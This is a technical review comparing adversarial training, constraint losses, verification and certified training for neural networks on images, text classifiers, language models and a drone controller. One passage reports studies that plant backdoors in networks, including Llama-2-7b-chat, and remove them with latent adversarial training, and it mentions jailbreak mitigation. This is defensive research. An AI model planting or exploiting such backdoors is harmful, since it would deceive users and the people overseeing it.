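The two constraint losses gave almost the same constraint security, but the fuzzy-logic network misclassified more than four times as many unaltered images. Since standard robustness doesn't require correct answers, the fuzzy-logic loss may simply have made the network's outputs more alike. The figures also slightly overstate performance, because the researchers used test-set results to choose the best of each network's last ten passes.

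Flinkow and colleagues didn't train a network with augmentation or ordinary adversarial training in this experiment. The rise from 0.49% to 92.38% is therefore the combined effect of the constraint and the search.

The 2026 experiments also used PGD throughout, and changing the logic had a large effect on constraint security. For classification robustness on MNIST, constraint security under attacks on the QLL loss ranged from almost zero with Gödel logic to about two thirds with QLL.

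This seems to contradict the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, where the loss had a small effect. The results probably differ because in constraint training, the loss also guides the search. Cross-entropy and KL divergence both give PGD a useful gradient almost everywhere, while DL2 and the fuzzy logics sometimes give it none. Changing the logic therefore also changes how well the search works, and the 2026 experiments can't separate the two effects.

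The same experiments include a test with pictures of dice, in which the network must identify the visible faces. The constraint requires it to predict exactly one face from each opposite pair, with epsilon at 4/255. Under attacks on their own training loss, DL2 networks had 90.0% constraint security and QLL networks had 51.5%. As with the other conditions, this comparison is unfair to QLL because its networks faced the attack with the more informative gradient. Ordinary accuracy was between 82% and 86% for every logic and 83.8% without one, differences within the variation between seeds.

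### When a constraint loss works without a search

A constraint loss can work without a search if the network often violates the condition at the points where the program checks it. Flinkow and colleagues made this point in 2023 when reviewing DL2's original experiments with conditions that only involve images from the training set. On Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary network already satisfied the robustness condition 94.5% of the time, and DL2 raised this only to 98.36%. For the Lipschitz condition, DL2 raised the rate from 5.62% to 99.78%.

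The strictness of the condition therefore affects how much a constraint loss could achieve at random points. In the study by Casadio and colleagues, random points almost never violated standard robustness with a delta of 10, so there was almost nothing to penalise. In the 2025 MNIST experiment, with a larger ball and a delta of 0.05, about one random point in seven violated it. Training on those points would have given the loss some violations to reduce, but it might have left the rarer ones that an attacker finds.

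None of these image experiments compares a network trained with a constraint loss at random points to one trained with the same loss at PGD points. A full comparison would train networks with every combination of perturbation (random, FGSM or PGD) and loss (cross-entropy or a constraint loss), using fresh perturbations, equal weights on the original images and several seeds. It would also have to attack every network with the same loss, preferably one without a floor at zero.

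## What verification shows about trained networks

Most comparisons of these training methods rely on attacks, which can miss violations. A verifier can often determine whether any violations exist around a given image. Some constraint losses rank in the opposite order when networks are compared by verification instead of attacks. Some methods also train networks using the bounds that verifiers compute, so they need no sampled points.

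### How a verifier works

For classification robustness, a verifier looks for the correct class's smallest lead over any other class anywhere in the ball around an input. If that minimum is above zero, the ball contains no adversarial example. Any point where the lead is negative is a counterexample. Albarghouthi explains that people verify conditions like this instead of correctness in general because proving a cat classifier correct would require a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat, which nobody can give.

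Checking the condition exactly is hard because of the ReLUs. If a ReLU's input keeps the same sign throughout the ball, the ReLU acts as a linear function there. If its input can have either sign, the verifier has to consider two cases. Once the verifier has fixed a case for every such ReLU, the whole network is linear, and linear programming quickly finds the smallest lead. But 40 such ReLUs give about a trillion combinations of cases. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

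Modern verifiers avoid checking most combinations by a method called branch and bound:

1. Compute a cheap lower bound on the correct class's lead over the whole ball.
2. If the bound is above zero, stop, because the condition holds.
3. Otherwise, pick an undecided ReLU and split the problem into its two cases.
4. Repeat from step 1 for each case. The bound is usually tighter now, because one more ReLU is linear.

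A verifier that can run this process to the end is complete: it eventually finds either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier is faster because it stops after the quickly computed bound, but when that bound is negative, it can't determine whether the network violates the condition or the bound is just loose.

In practice, complete verifiers also have a time limit. "Unknown" after a timeout means that the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample. If it proves the condition for 24% of images and times out on 29%, the condition holds for between 24% and 53% of them.

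### Proofs for networks trained with different logics

The 2026 experiments by Flinkow and colleagues on Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) provide the most detailed comparison of attacks and proofs for constraint-trained networks. The figures below are averages over five seeds, with Marabou limited to 30 seconds per image. The attack was AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets step sizes automatically, using the same loss each network was trained on.

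| Condition | Logic in training | Attack finds no violation | Proved | Counterexample | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classification robustness, MNIST, ε = 0.1 | DL2 | 100% | 24.2% | 46.6% | 29.2% |
| Strong classification robustness, MNIST, ε = 0.1 | QLL | 100% | 93.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Classification robustness, MNIST, ε = 0.2 | Gödel | 94.7% | 0% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Classification robustness, MNIST, ε = 0.2 | Łukasiewicz | 92.3% | 0% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
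| Classification robustness, MNIST, ε = 0.2 | DL2 | 70.4% | 10.4% | 63.2% | 26.4% |
| Classification robustness, MNIST, ε = 0.2 | QLL | 67.7% | 46.0% | 24.0% | 30.0% |
| Clothing and footwear, Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | DL2 | 99.8% | 31.0% | 32.4% | 36.6% |
| Clothing and footwear, Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | QLL | 99.0% | 87.2% | 0.8% | 12.0% |

On strong classification robustness, DL2 and QLL were indistinguishable under attack, but Marabou proved the condition almost four times as often for QLL as for DL2. As in the attack experiments, QLL's advantage comes from its loss having no floor at zero. STL, which uses the same loss as QLL for this condition, also reached 93.4%.

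DL2 training made the networks more robust, but over a smaller region than intended. For a ball half as wide, with epsilon at 0.05, Marabou proved the condition for 95.6% of images after DL2 training, compared with 66.6% after ordinary training.

The fuzzy logics did much worse. On classification robustness, networks trained with each of the four that Flinkow and colleagues tested appeared 92 to 95% secure under attack, but Marabou did not prove the condition for any image. It timed out on fewer than 1% of images, so a longer time limit could hardly have changed the result. Networks trained without a constraint also scored 0% in verification.

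The attack missed nearly every violation because its search stalled, as it can with DL2's clipped loss. In these logics, the statement "the correct class scores at least as high as the rival" has a truth value of exactly 1 whenever it holds, so the gradient is zero at most of the points near a correctly classified image. The random tests support this explanation. Random noise satisfied the condition about 95% of the time, so the gradient attack found hardly more violations than random sampling would. Training had so little effect because it used the same kind of search.

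Like the attack results, the shares of proofs vary a lot between seeds. The standard deviation is 23.2 points for QLL's 46.0% and 21.6 points for DL2's 10.4%. One fairly successful run and four near-failures would produce roughly the DL2 spread. Even for these tiny networks, verification took almost nine days of computing, compared with less than four for training.

QLL only tied on strong classification robustness, so Flinkow and colleagues' claim that it beat every other logic on every constraint is too strong. In a version of the dice test that only forbids predicting two opposite faces together, the best STL setting reached 82.4% and the best QLL setting 82.9%, on only 68 test images. The clothing condition is better evidence for QLL's connectives, because STL reached only 25.8% at the setting where QLL reached 87.2%.

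### Interval bounds

A PGD-based loss depends on the network's output at one point in the ball, so it makes proofs easier only indirectly. Certified training instead puts a verifier's bound into the loss. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces every number in the network with a range.

Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b from two pixels with values a = 0.5 and b = 0.3. If epsilon is 0.1, a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.2 and 0.4. The neuron's smallest value is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4, and its largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. A ReLU leaves this range unchanged because all of it is positive. The program passes the range to the next layer and continues until it has a range for every class score. This covers every point in the ball and takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

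The range for this single neuron is exact, but combining ranges introduces errors. Suppose the correct class scores 2a + b, which lies between 1.0 and 1.6, and a wrong class scores 2a − b. The correct class always leads by 2b, which is at least 0.4. Interval arithmetic subtracts the wrong class's highest score from the correct class's lowest score and gets 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, so it can't prove that the correct class leads. The wrong class scores highest when a = 0.6 and the correct class scores lowest when a = 0.4, but the ranges don't show that these extremes need different inputs.

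In this example, the range for the lead is three times as wide as it should be (0 to 1.2 instead of 0.4 to 0.8). If every layer of a network had the same effect, ten layers would make the ranges almost 60,000 times too wide, so interval bounds are usually useless for an ordinary network. Training with interval bounds works because the network can learn weights that make the bounds tight.

The loss takes the lowest possible lead over each other class and applies cross-entropy to those leads. For any image,

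loss at the PGD point ≤ worst loss in the ball ≤ loss from the interval bounds.

With two classes, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−lead)). If an attack on the example above stops at a point where the lead is 0.5, the loss there is 0.47. The worst loss in the ball is 0.51, and the interval loss is 0.69. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the point the attack finds, which is meant to lower the worst loss too but may not. Interval training lowers the interval loss, which limits the worst loss, at least for the training images.

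Interval training is hard to start because the bounds are so loose at first. Gowal and colleagues addressed this by gradually increasing epsilon over hundreds of passes through the data, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) describe in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Later work shortened this schedule with better starting weights and extra penalties.

Loose intervals have generally worked best for training so far, although one would expect tighter bounds to produce better networks. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the intervals' smoothness. Tighter methods give a loss that can jump when the weights change slightly, which makes it harder to minimise.

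### Mixing bounds with attacks

Networks trained only on interval bounds are easy to verify but not very accurate, because the loss also penalises violations that can't occur. The best recent methods therefore combine interval bounds with PGD. MTL-IBP does so most directly:

loss = (1 − α) × loss at the PGD point + α × loss from the interval bounds.

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives pure interval training. SABR instead finds a PGD point and computes interval bounds for a small box around it, so the ranges start out narrower. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.

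A mixed loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not guarantee robustness. The guarantee comes from running a complete verifier after training, which De Palma allowed to take up to 600 seconds per image.

The newest methods in this group add a teacher, a network of the same design that has already been adversarially trained. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to produce internal features similar to the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) proposes AD-CERT, which trains the new network to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original. Both methods also include interval bounds.

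Melis and colleagues varied the weight of the interval loss on Tiny ImageNet. As they lowered it, accuracy rose steadily on both unaltered and attacked images. The share of images proven robust also rose at first, then fell sharply. A little adversarial training appears to help even when provable robustness is the only goal, since a verifier can't prove robustness that a network doesn't have.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

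Another approach limits how fast the scores can change through the design of the network. If the vector of scores moves by at most L times the Euclidean distance that the input moves, the gap between two scores changes by at most √2 × L times that distance. The prediction therefore can't change within a radius of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L).

A gap of 0.6 gives a radius of 0.42 when L = 1, but only 0.042 when L = 10. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that this certificate takes a single forward pass, because L is fixed and the gap can be read from the scores. They also note that it guarantees stability but not correctness. If the network is confidently wrong about an image, it stays wrong throughout the radius. Papers therefore report certified accuracy, which counts only images whose classification is both correct and proven stable.

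Computing a useful Lipschitz constant for an ordinary network is hard. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound, but it can be much too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4.

Designers avoid this by building each layer so that its constant is at most 1. Many use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so no layer stretches one direction while shrinking another. A penalty can push ordinary weights towards orthogonality, but it controls the constant only approximately. Stricter methods either compute each weight matrix from unrestricted numbers with a formula that guarantees the limit, or keep the matrices orthogonal at every training step.

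The network must also learn large gaps between its scores, or the certificates will be correct but tiny. One common loss is

max(√2 × L × ε − lead of the correct class, 0).

Like DL2's loss, this constraint loss has a floor at zero, but it uses no search that the floor could stall. When the loss is zero at the original image, the condition holds at every point in the Euclidean ball around that image. DL2's search-based loss for Lipschitz robustness does not guarantee this.

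The method rules out the standard vision transformers that do well with adversarial training, because transformer attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Certified and empirical accuracy

The next table compares accuracy under attack with certified accuracy, using the cube and the same epsilon for both. The rows for SABR and pure interval training come from a comparison in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). SortNet is a specialised network with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The PGD rows are De Palma's teacher networks, and their certified figures cover only the first 500 test images because verifying such networks takes so long. The 2026 results under attack use AutoAttack.

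| Dataset and epsilon | Training | Unaltered images | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.5% | 65.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Interval bounds only | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
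| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | not given | 40.39% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The certified accuracy of 1.2% in the PGD rows means that the verifier could rarely finish a proof. It doesn't mean that the network fails on the other images, since AutoAttack found no adversarial example for most of them. Similarly, Melis and colleagues gave the verifier up to 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images in every setting, and it proved none of them for their PGD-trained teachers. For the fuzzy-logic networks, by contrast, Marabou produced actual counterexamples.

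For networks with certified training, attacks and proofs give nearly the same robust accuracy. The AD-CERT network at 8/255 is robust on between 35.84% and 36.69% of test images, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. The PGD-trained network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from about zero to 41.62%. A value near the upper end seems much more likely because AutoAttack is hard to withstand, but nobody has proved it.

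That certainty comes with a large loss of accuracy on unaltered images. At 8/255, the CC-Dist networks are 23 points less accurate than the PGD-trained teacher on these images and 5 points less accurate under attack. At 2/255, the gaps are much smaller, at about 7 and 3 points. These are also small, seven-layer networks. The RobustBench leader's 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack is nearly twice SortNet's certified accuracy. An engineer who needs the best performance against known attacks would still choose adversarial training.

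Certified accuracy has improved slowly at the larger epsilon, 8/255. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, pure interval training certifies 35.28% of CIFAR-10 images at that epsilon, about half a percentage point less than AD-CERT. The newer methods mainly improve accuracy on unaltered images. SortNet's lead on CIFAR-10 doesn't carry over to Tiny ImageNet, where it certifies 18.18% of images, ten percentage points less than AD-CERT.

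Most Lipschitz-bounded networks give certificates for Euclidean distance, which makes them hard to compare with the cube results. BRONet, introduced in the 2025 paper on block reflector layers, is 81.6% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 68.8% accurate under a cube attack with an epsilon of 2/255. Its certified accuracy is 42.5% at a Euclidean radius of 108/255. A ball of that radius contains a cube with an epsilon of about 1.95/255, so accuracy under attack is roughly 26 points higher than certified accuracy at nearly the same epsilon. Part of this gap exists because the certificate covers a far larger region than the cube.

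These networks now scale much better than before. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained versions with up to two billion parameters by updating orthogonal matrices directly and replacing convolutions with simple shifts of the image features. With generated training images, its best CIFAR-10 network reached 92.7% accuracy on unaltered images and 55.8% certified accuracy at the same radius of 108/255. On ImageNet, one network reached 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, and another, trained for larger perturbations, reached 22.4% at a radius of 1. For an image with 150,528 input values, even a radius of 1 covers only a cube with an epsilon of about 0.66/255, while adversarially trained ImageNet networks are usually tested at 4/255.

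Small differences between certified training methods may also reflect how well each group tuned its settings. Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically for the settings that gave each method its best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy. They often found better settings than the published ones, and recent progress looked smaller than originally reported, especially at larger epsilons. SABR generally did best when they favoured ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP when they favoured certified accuracy. The 0.65-point difference between AD-CERT and CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is therefore weak evidence that AD-CERT is better, particularly as CC-Dist is more accurate on unaltered images.

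## Comparisons on text, language models and controllers

Most comparisons of these training methods use images, and the epsilon-ball suits images well. Any list of pixel values between 0 and 1 is an image, and all pixels share one scale, so it makes sense to let each change by the same amount. Sentences and sensor readings have neither property, so researchers have to define a different region for them before comparing ways of searching it.

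### Boxes instead of balls

A text classifier usually works on numbers instead of words. A separate network, called an embedding model, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, or vector, ideally giving similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. But almost no vectors correspond to actual sentences. A small ball around a sentence's vector may contain no other sentence's vector. If so, a proof that the classifier is robust within that ball would be correct but useless.

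Sensor readings differ in units and ranges. The drone controller that Flinkow and colleagues studied in 2025 has six inputs, including a horizontal position that varies by about 41 metres and a pitch rate that varies by 0.41. An epsilon of 0.1 would be 0.2% of the first range and 24% of the second. Rescaling the inputs would fix this, but an epsilon-ball still couldn't express a one-sided limit such as a minimum distance.

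A box solves both problems by giving each coordinate its own limits:

lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every coordinate i.

The cube is the special case where the limits lie epsilon below and epsilon above the original value.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, build a box around a sentence and its rewordings by embedding them all and taking the smallest and largest value of each coordinate as the limits. Suppose a sentence has the vector (0.20, 0.50) and two rewordings have (0.26, 0.51) and (0.23, 0.48). The box runs from 0.20 to 0.26 in the first coordinate and from 0.48 to 0.51 in the second. A cube centred on the original sentence needs an epsilon of 0.06 to contain all three points, which gives it eight times the area of the box. With 30 coordinates in the same proportions, the cube's volume would be about 35 trillion times the box's.

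PGD needs little change to search a box. Projection moves any coordinate outside the box to its nearest limit, and each coordinate has its own step size. In the example, a single step size of 0.03 would cross the whole box in the second coordinate but only half of it in the first.

### Text classifiers

Casadio and colleagues used two datasets. One has 6,800 questions, half of which ask, more or less clearly, whether the user is talking to a machine. The other has 2,917 queries, 1,417 of them medical. A chatbot's designers might want a guarantee that a filter recognises such questions however people phrase them. The classifier was small, with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units.

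The researchers generated rewordings automatically by adding typing errors, making changes such as dropping a word or changing the tense, or having a language model called Polyjuice rewrite whole medical queries. The table shows how many of these rewordings fell inside each kind of region, and how many regions the verifier ERAN could prove safe for an ordinarily trained classifier.

| Dataset | Region | Rewordings inside | Regions proved |
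|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | Cube, ε = 0.005 | 1.95% | 88.67% |
| Robot questions | Cube, ε = 0.05 | 38.47% | 0.00% |
| Robot questions | Box from word changes | 47.67% | 1.80% |
| Medical | Cube, ε = 0.005 | 0.09% | 97.86% |
| Medical | Cube, ε = 0.05 | 28.49% | 5.00% |
| Medical | Box from Polyjuice rewordings | 28.74% | 50.09% |

The small cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no other sentences. The boxes do better than the larger cubes on both measures. The word boxes have about the same average volume as those cubes, so their advantage comes from their shape. The comparison somewhat favours the boxes, because the test sentences include the same kinds of rewording that the researchers used to build the boxes.

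They then compared three ways of training. Augmentation added five or six rewordings of each positive sentence (a robot question or a medical query) to the training data. Adversarial training ran PGD inside either the cubes or the boxes. The next table gives accuracy on the original test sentences and the share of boxes that Marabou verified. The boxes are built from word changes in the robot columns and from Polyjuice rewordings in the medical columns.

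| Training | Robot, accuracy | Robot, proved | Medical, accuracy | Medical, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.57% | 11.69% | 94.49% | 61.57% |
| Augmentation, typing errors | 93.20% | 13.90% | 93.46% | 49.65% |
| Augmentation, word changes or Polyjuice | 94.59% | 11.30% | 93.19% | 38.22% |
| PGD in cubes, ε = 0.05 | 92.24% | 41.93% | 95.04% | 66.22% |
| PGD in boxes from typing errors | 92.51% | 41.93% | 95.09% | 76.58% |
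| PGD in boxes from word changes or Polyjuice | 92.37% | 45.12% | 93.49% | 82.24% |

Adversarial training made the classifiers much easier to verify, with little or no loss of accuracy. The claim by Casadio and colleagues that augmentation made verification harder holds for the medical data, but on the robot questions, augmentation with typing errors slightly raised the share that Marabou proved for every kind of box.

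They also conclude that knowledge of the rewordings was key to successful training. The robot results don't support this very well, because PGD in plain cubes achieved 30 of the 33 points gained with word boxes. Most of the benefit there seems to come from searching with gradients, as it does for images. On the medical data, training on boxes did clearly better in Marabou's results, but ERAN verified slightly more Polyjuice boxes for the cube-trained network (59.76%) than for the network trained on them (57.36%).

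This test also favours adversarial training over augmentation. Most points in a box are not the embedding of any sentence. PGD trains the classifier on such points, while augmentation uses only real rewordings. A classifier could fail verification because of points that no user can produce, so the verified rates don't establish which method handles actual rewordings better.

Casadio and colleagues tested adversarial training on reworded sentences. For these experiments, they built the boxes from a wider mix of rewordings, including some by the language model Vicuna. The ordinary classifier recognised 71.86% of reworded robot questions, and the adversarially trained one recognised 94.66%. But only 81.25% of the adversarially trained classifier's positive answers were correct, compared with 94.77% for the ordinary one. With a larger embedding model, this share fell from 95.49% to 58.46% after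 adversarial training, so the filter would have stopped many harmless questions.

The value of a proof about a box also depends on the quality of the rewordings that define it. Two people checked a sample of Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions and judged that 20% and 24% of them no longer fit the original label. This caused few visible errors, since at most 3 of 3,400 boxes were verified and also contained a sentence from the wrong class.

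### Random and adversarial perturbations in language models

Words are discrete, so an attacker can't change one by a small gradient step. Researchers who train language models on perturbations therefore often add them to the word embeddings. Latent adversarial training instead adds them to the network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. If f is the part of the network before the chosen layer and g is the part after it, the search looks for the δ of limited size that maximises

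loss of g(f(x) + δ).

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) compared latent adversarial training with adversarial training on inputs or embeddings. It also included a control that added random perturbations of the same size to the activations, to isolate the effect of searching for adversarial ones.

In each experiment, the researchers planted backdoors in a network and then fine-tuned it on clean data with one of the three kinds of perturbation. They wanted the network to forget the backdoors and withstand problems absent from its training, without getting worse at its ordinary task. They trained with several perturbation sizes and compared the best trade-offs.

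For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, latent adversarial training gave all the best trade-offs, ahead of both random perturbations and ordinary adversarial training. The tests used 18 attacks of types not used in training. Ordinary adversarial training made most versions of the network less robust to these attacks.

The results for text were weaker. For a DeBERTa language model trained to recognise descriptions of injuries, latent adversarial training did best only where ordinary performance and robustness were fairly balanced. Elsewhere, random perturbations or perturbed embeddings sometimes did as well or better. Over the whole range of trade-offs, latent adversarial training outperformed perturbed embeddings by only about 1%.

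The third task used Llama-2-7b-chat, a chatbot model with seven billion parameters. The researchers first trained it on both desirable and undesirable text, then tried to make it forget the undesirable text by fine-tuning it on 10,000 desirable examples. Latent adversarial training worked better than perturbing embeddings for forgetting the text on one dataset, and the two methods differed little on the other. For removing backdoors, each method worked better on one of the datasets, although the backdoors were identical. Under some settings, all three kinds of perturbation, including random noise, made a backdoor more entrenched.

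Gradient search thus had a clear advantage over random noise for images, but not consistently for text. One likely reason is that the tests differed from the training. When researchers test an image classifier with PGD in the same ball it was trained on, the training search closely matches the test. Here the researchers tested for backdoors and human-written trick sentences, and the worst perturbation of the activations may have little to do with either. They also chose the layer by trying several and keeping one that worked well, which probably overstates the latent method's performance. They acknowledge that the method is less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and takes more effort to configure.

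Later designs keep the gradient search and change other parts of the training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) compares the original Llama-2-7b-chat with one version trained on perturbed embeddings and another trained on perturbed activations in the fourth layer. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses as a baseline a version of latent adversarial training that pairs every training prompt with a harmful and a harmless answer. This version uses sixteen PGD steps to search for perturbations that make the harmful answer more likely and the harmless one less likely, then trains the model to make the harmless answer more likely and the harmful one less likely.

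*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies eight PGD steps at four depths of three newer models with about seven to nine billion parameters. Its loss directly penalises the probability that the perturbed model leaks specified information, much as a constraint loss penalises a stated violation. Other terms in the loss reward safe answers and keep the model close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts.

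### A drone controller

The 2025 framework by Flinkow and colleagues combines boxes with constraint losses. For a condition of the form "if x is in the box, then Q holds for the network's output", it minimises a weighted sum of the prediction loss and the largest constraint loss that PGD finds in the box. The existing GradNorm algorithm sets the weights automatically.

The researchers tested it on a controller for a small gliding drone, modelled on the winged seeds of the Javan cucumber. The drone should descend along the line y = −x, and the network steers it by shifting its centre of mass to a position between 0.181 and 0.193. They trained for four conditions separately:

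1. Far above the line, the drone pitches down (output at least 0.187).
2. Close to the line and at a suitable angle, the output stays between 0.184 and 0.190.
3. Just above the line, pitching down quickly and moving fast, the drone pitches up (output at most 0.187).
4. Close to the line, the output satisfies Lipschitz robustness with L = 0.3.

In the table, the error is the root mean squared error as a share of the output range. Each condition has one row for all the fuzzy logics. Condition 2 joins two comparisons with "and", so the researchers tested four fuzzy logics on it separately.

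| Condition | Training | Error | Constraint accuracy (random) | Constraint security (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 3.0% | 96.88% | 34.38% |
| 1 | DL2 | 5.5% | 100% | 98.44% |
| 1 | Fuzzy | 5.7% | 100% | 98.44% |
| 2 | Ordinary | 3.0% | 23.44% | 0% |
| 2 | DL2 | 8.6% | 100% | 95.31% |
| 2 | Fuzzy (four logics) | 9.0–9.4% | 100% | 82.81–85.94% |
| 3 | Ordinary | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | DL2 | 10.2% | 100% | 95.31% |
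| 3 | Fuzzy | 9.7% | 100% | 92.19% |
| 4 | Ordinary | 3.0% | 57.81% | 0% |
| 4 | DL2 | 15.4% | 100% | 71.88% |
| 4 | Fuzzy | 18.0% | 100% | 93.75% |

Constraint training greatly increased security on all four conditions, but the controller's error rose to between two and six times its original level. The ranking of the logics is less certain. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that the test used only 64 inputs. DL2's lead on condition 3 would then be two inputs, while the fuzzy logic's lead on condition 4 would be 14, which is harder to attribute to the choice of test inputs.

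Some of the boxes fit their conditions badly. Whether the drone is above the line depends on its height and horizontal position together, and a box can't represent that. Flinkow and colleagues instead take the horizontal position from a training example. For an example at x = 10, condition 1 covers every height above −8. Unless the program also fixes x, the condition then includes x = 1, y = −7, which is six metres below the line, and pitching down is the wrong response there. Condition 3 also seems to contain a misprint, because it defines "moving fast" as a forward velocity of at most −0.3 metres per second, while the listed velocities start at 0.97.

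In the ordinary network, random samples often violated the conditions, at least 42% of the time on three of the four. All the trained networks satisfied their conditions on every random sample, though PGD still found violations. A constraint loss at random points would therefore have penalised many points at first but, as in the 2021 image study, almost none by the end.

The comparison between random samples and PGD is uneven, however, because each input got one random sample, while PGD took 50 steps from each of 80 starting points. About 3% of random samples violated condition 1 in the ordinary network. If that rate were the same around every input, 100 random draws would find a violation 96% of the time, more often than PGD did. The violations may well cluster around a few inputs, but with only six dimensions, a fair test could show a much smaller gap between the two methods than there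 is for images.

### Random sampling with five inputs

ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises uncrewed aircraft on avoiding collisions, is a better test of random sampling in few dimensions. Its 45 small networks each take five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Each network scores five possible actions and recommends the one with the lowest score. Verification researchers have used ACAS Xu as a benchmark for years, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) still includes it, with ten conditions and 186 combinations of network and condition to check.

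Condition 2 is a typical example. Its box requires a distance of at least 55,948 feet, a speed of at least 1,145 feet per second for the system's own aircraft and at most 60 for the other, and leaves both angles free. Inside the box, "clear of conflict" must never have the highest score, which marks the least recommended action. The constraint is therefore an "or" of four comparisons, since at least one of the other four scores must be higher. DL2 multiplies the losses in an "or", so a violation in which the score for "clear of conflict" exceeds the others by 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 has a loss of only 0.0006.

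*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) estimates what share of this box violates the condition. For four of the networks, the estimated intervals range from 0.45–5.01% to 1.67–4.10%, with at least 99% confidence. At those rates, random sampling finds a violation after 20 to 220 draws on average, which takes a fraction of a second. The counting method needed about four hours per network. Ten thousand random draws would estimate a rate of 2% more precisely, to within about 0.4 percentage points at the same confidence level.

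Random sampling is a good way to find these violations, but proving that a condition holds takes a verifier. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) reports that the best tool settled all 186 cases, finding counterexamples in 47 and proving the condition in the other 139. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) reports that a random-testing tool called randgen came last, with an overall score of 1.9 against the winner's 779.7. That score also covers image networks and rewards proofs, so it doesn't measure how well sampling finds violations in networks with five inputs.

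Violations can be rare even when a network has few inputs. In the six-input collision network that Webb and colleagues tested, ten billion random samples missed every violation of 8 conditions. The chance that a random sample finds a violation depends on the share of the box that violates the condition, and a large number of dimensions is only one reason that share can be small.

Random sampling also finds fewer violations as training succeeds. The training data for ACAS Xu is not public, so Flinkow and colleagues used a drone instead, but arithmetic shows the difficulty. If 2% of a box violates a condition, a program that draws 100 random points per update will find about two violations each time. Once training has reduced the share to 1 in 100,000, it will find one about every thousand updates, and the remaining violations will have almost no influence on the weights. A gradient search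 can still find them if the loss has a useful slope.
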